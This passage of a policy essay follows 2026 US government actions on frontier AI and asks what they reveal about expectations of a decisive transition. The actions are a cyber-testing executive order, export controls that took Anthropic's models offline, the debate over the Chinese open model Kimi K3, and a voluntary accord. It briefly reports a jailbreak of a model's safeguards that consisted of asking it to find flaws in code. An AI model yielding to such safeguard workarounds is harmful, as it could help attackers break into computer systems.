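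It was a short victory. On 2 June Trump signed a very similar order, and the main change was that 90 days had become 30, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, points out. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the following process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop secret tests of how well models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks.
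2. The head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
4. Developers and the government together choose the partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the models early.

The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that officials would use a voluntary scheme to gain control over much more than security.

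The episode gives little indication of whether the people who lobbied Trump expect a decisive transition. According to Axios's source, the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", which is a reason to oppose almost any rule on any technology. The order shows that officials had come to see some models as dangerous, but only as tools for breaking into computers. It has no provision for a model that improves itself or escapes human control.

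### Anthropic's models go offline

But ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

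Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter had given no details. The company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if the law sets out a clear and fair process.

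In late June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that the commerce department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June and that Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

Export controls normally stop companies from sending weapons or sensitive technology abroad. Lutnick used them to control who could access a model over the internet, which Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein objects that the government has enormous power over such models but no clear standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

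Accelerationists' response seemed inconsistent with their fear of central control. Masnick noted that some investors who had feared such power under Biden now cheered it, and Verdon blamed the clash on Anthropic's lead. The free-market R Street Institute was more consistent, describing the ban as the compulsory approval system that Trump's June order had ruled out. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wondered whether the government was using the law to attack Anthropic.

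The administration and Anthropic were already on bad terms. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the government use them for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never given an American company. If the ban was mainly a continuation of this quarrel, it is no evidence of how powerful AI is in officials' view.

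But spite doesn't explain everything. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI also initially limited the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, because the government asked it to. OpenAI was on good terms with the White House, so officials were probably worried about the models themselves as well. Recalling a model worldwide on a Friday evening also suggests that they didn't see AI as an ordinary household product.

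Even so, a government can fear a technology without expecting it to cause a decisive transition. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, though it did not expect encryption to bring about such a transition. The ban is evidence that officials thought these AI models were unusually powerful, but they were evidently worried about hacking.

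The officials involved were also different. Sacks had left by then and Krishnan was about to leave, while Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were gaining influence over AI policy. The ban is therefore better evidence that accelerationists had lost some control over policy than that they had changed their minds.

### An open model from China

The next month, accelerationists argued among themselves over a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. The model cost less than a tenth as much to use as Fable 5 and came first in a public ranking for building web pages. American AI shares lost about $470 billion in three days.

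These figures come from Huxiu's *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), an interview with the Chinese scholar Zheng Ge, who strongly favours open models and thinks American talk of security is mostly cover for protecting profits. He says the US government could not agree on a response. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of American models, and Bessent threatened sanctions, while Lutnick was more cautious.

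The industry split as well. Nearly 200 start-ups warned the White House that a ban on Chinese open models would kill American companies that had built their products on them. Two days later, 25 larger companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Palantir, signed a letter in support of open models. Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei said the company had never asked for a ban on open weights, but he wanted tighter chip controls and compulsory safety tests for every model before release.

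Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, called open models "inherently decelerationist" and was amazed that people who call themselves accelerationists welcomed them. He reasoned that free models reduce the revenue that pays for training new ones. For example, a laboratory that earns $20 billion a year and spends half of it on training has $10 billion for its next model. If a free rival forces it to halve its prices and it gains no new customers, that budget falls to $5 billion, and the next model arrives later or is weaker.

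Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, answered that one thing slows down while another speeds up. In the same example, customers save $10 billion, and many people who couldn't afford AI can now use it. Zheng compares this to steam and electricity, which made countries rich mainly by spreading through the economy.

Ball and Lambert could both be right, because Ball cares about how soon the best model improves and Lambert about how quickly everyone else gets to use what exists. Lambert's concern matters more to someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology, since most of the benefit of electricity came from its widespread use, while Ball's should matter more to someone waiting for superintelligence. Which concern an accelerationist puts first is therefore a better clue to what they expect than opposition to regulation is, but it is an imperfect one. Buterin expects superintelligence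 fairly soon and still favors open models, because he is afraid of who would otherwise control it.

The two sides also had commercial reasons for their positions. OpenAI sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so cheap models bring it more customers. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said American companies should use the Chinese models because they were excellent.

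The dispute was hardest for people who wanted both open technology and victory over China. The Action Plan had encouraged American open models, but the most attractive open model was now Chinese. A ban would have used government power to keep a cheap and useful technology from American start-ups.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of any kind and left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Even a program that sorts mail would qualify. The accord's name is therefore not a forecast of a decisive transition, and an official's use of the term doesn't show whether they expect superintelligence.

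On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Zuckerberg runs Meta and Musk runs SpaceX, which now includes xAI. In May both men helped stop an order on voluntary testing, but by December their companies had accepted outside auditors. They may have become more worried about their own models, and they may also have preferred promises to laws a Democratic Congress might write. Banks and food companies have auditors too, so even a sincere commitment wouldn't show that either man expects a decisive transition. The standards could be more revealing, because rules for AI systems that do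 AI research would suggest that somebody in the government is preparing for a takeoff. Standards that deal only with hacking and stolen data would resemble the June order.
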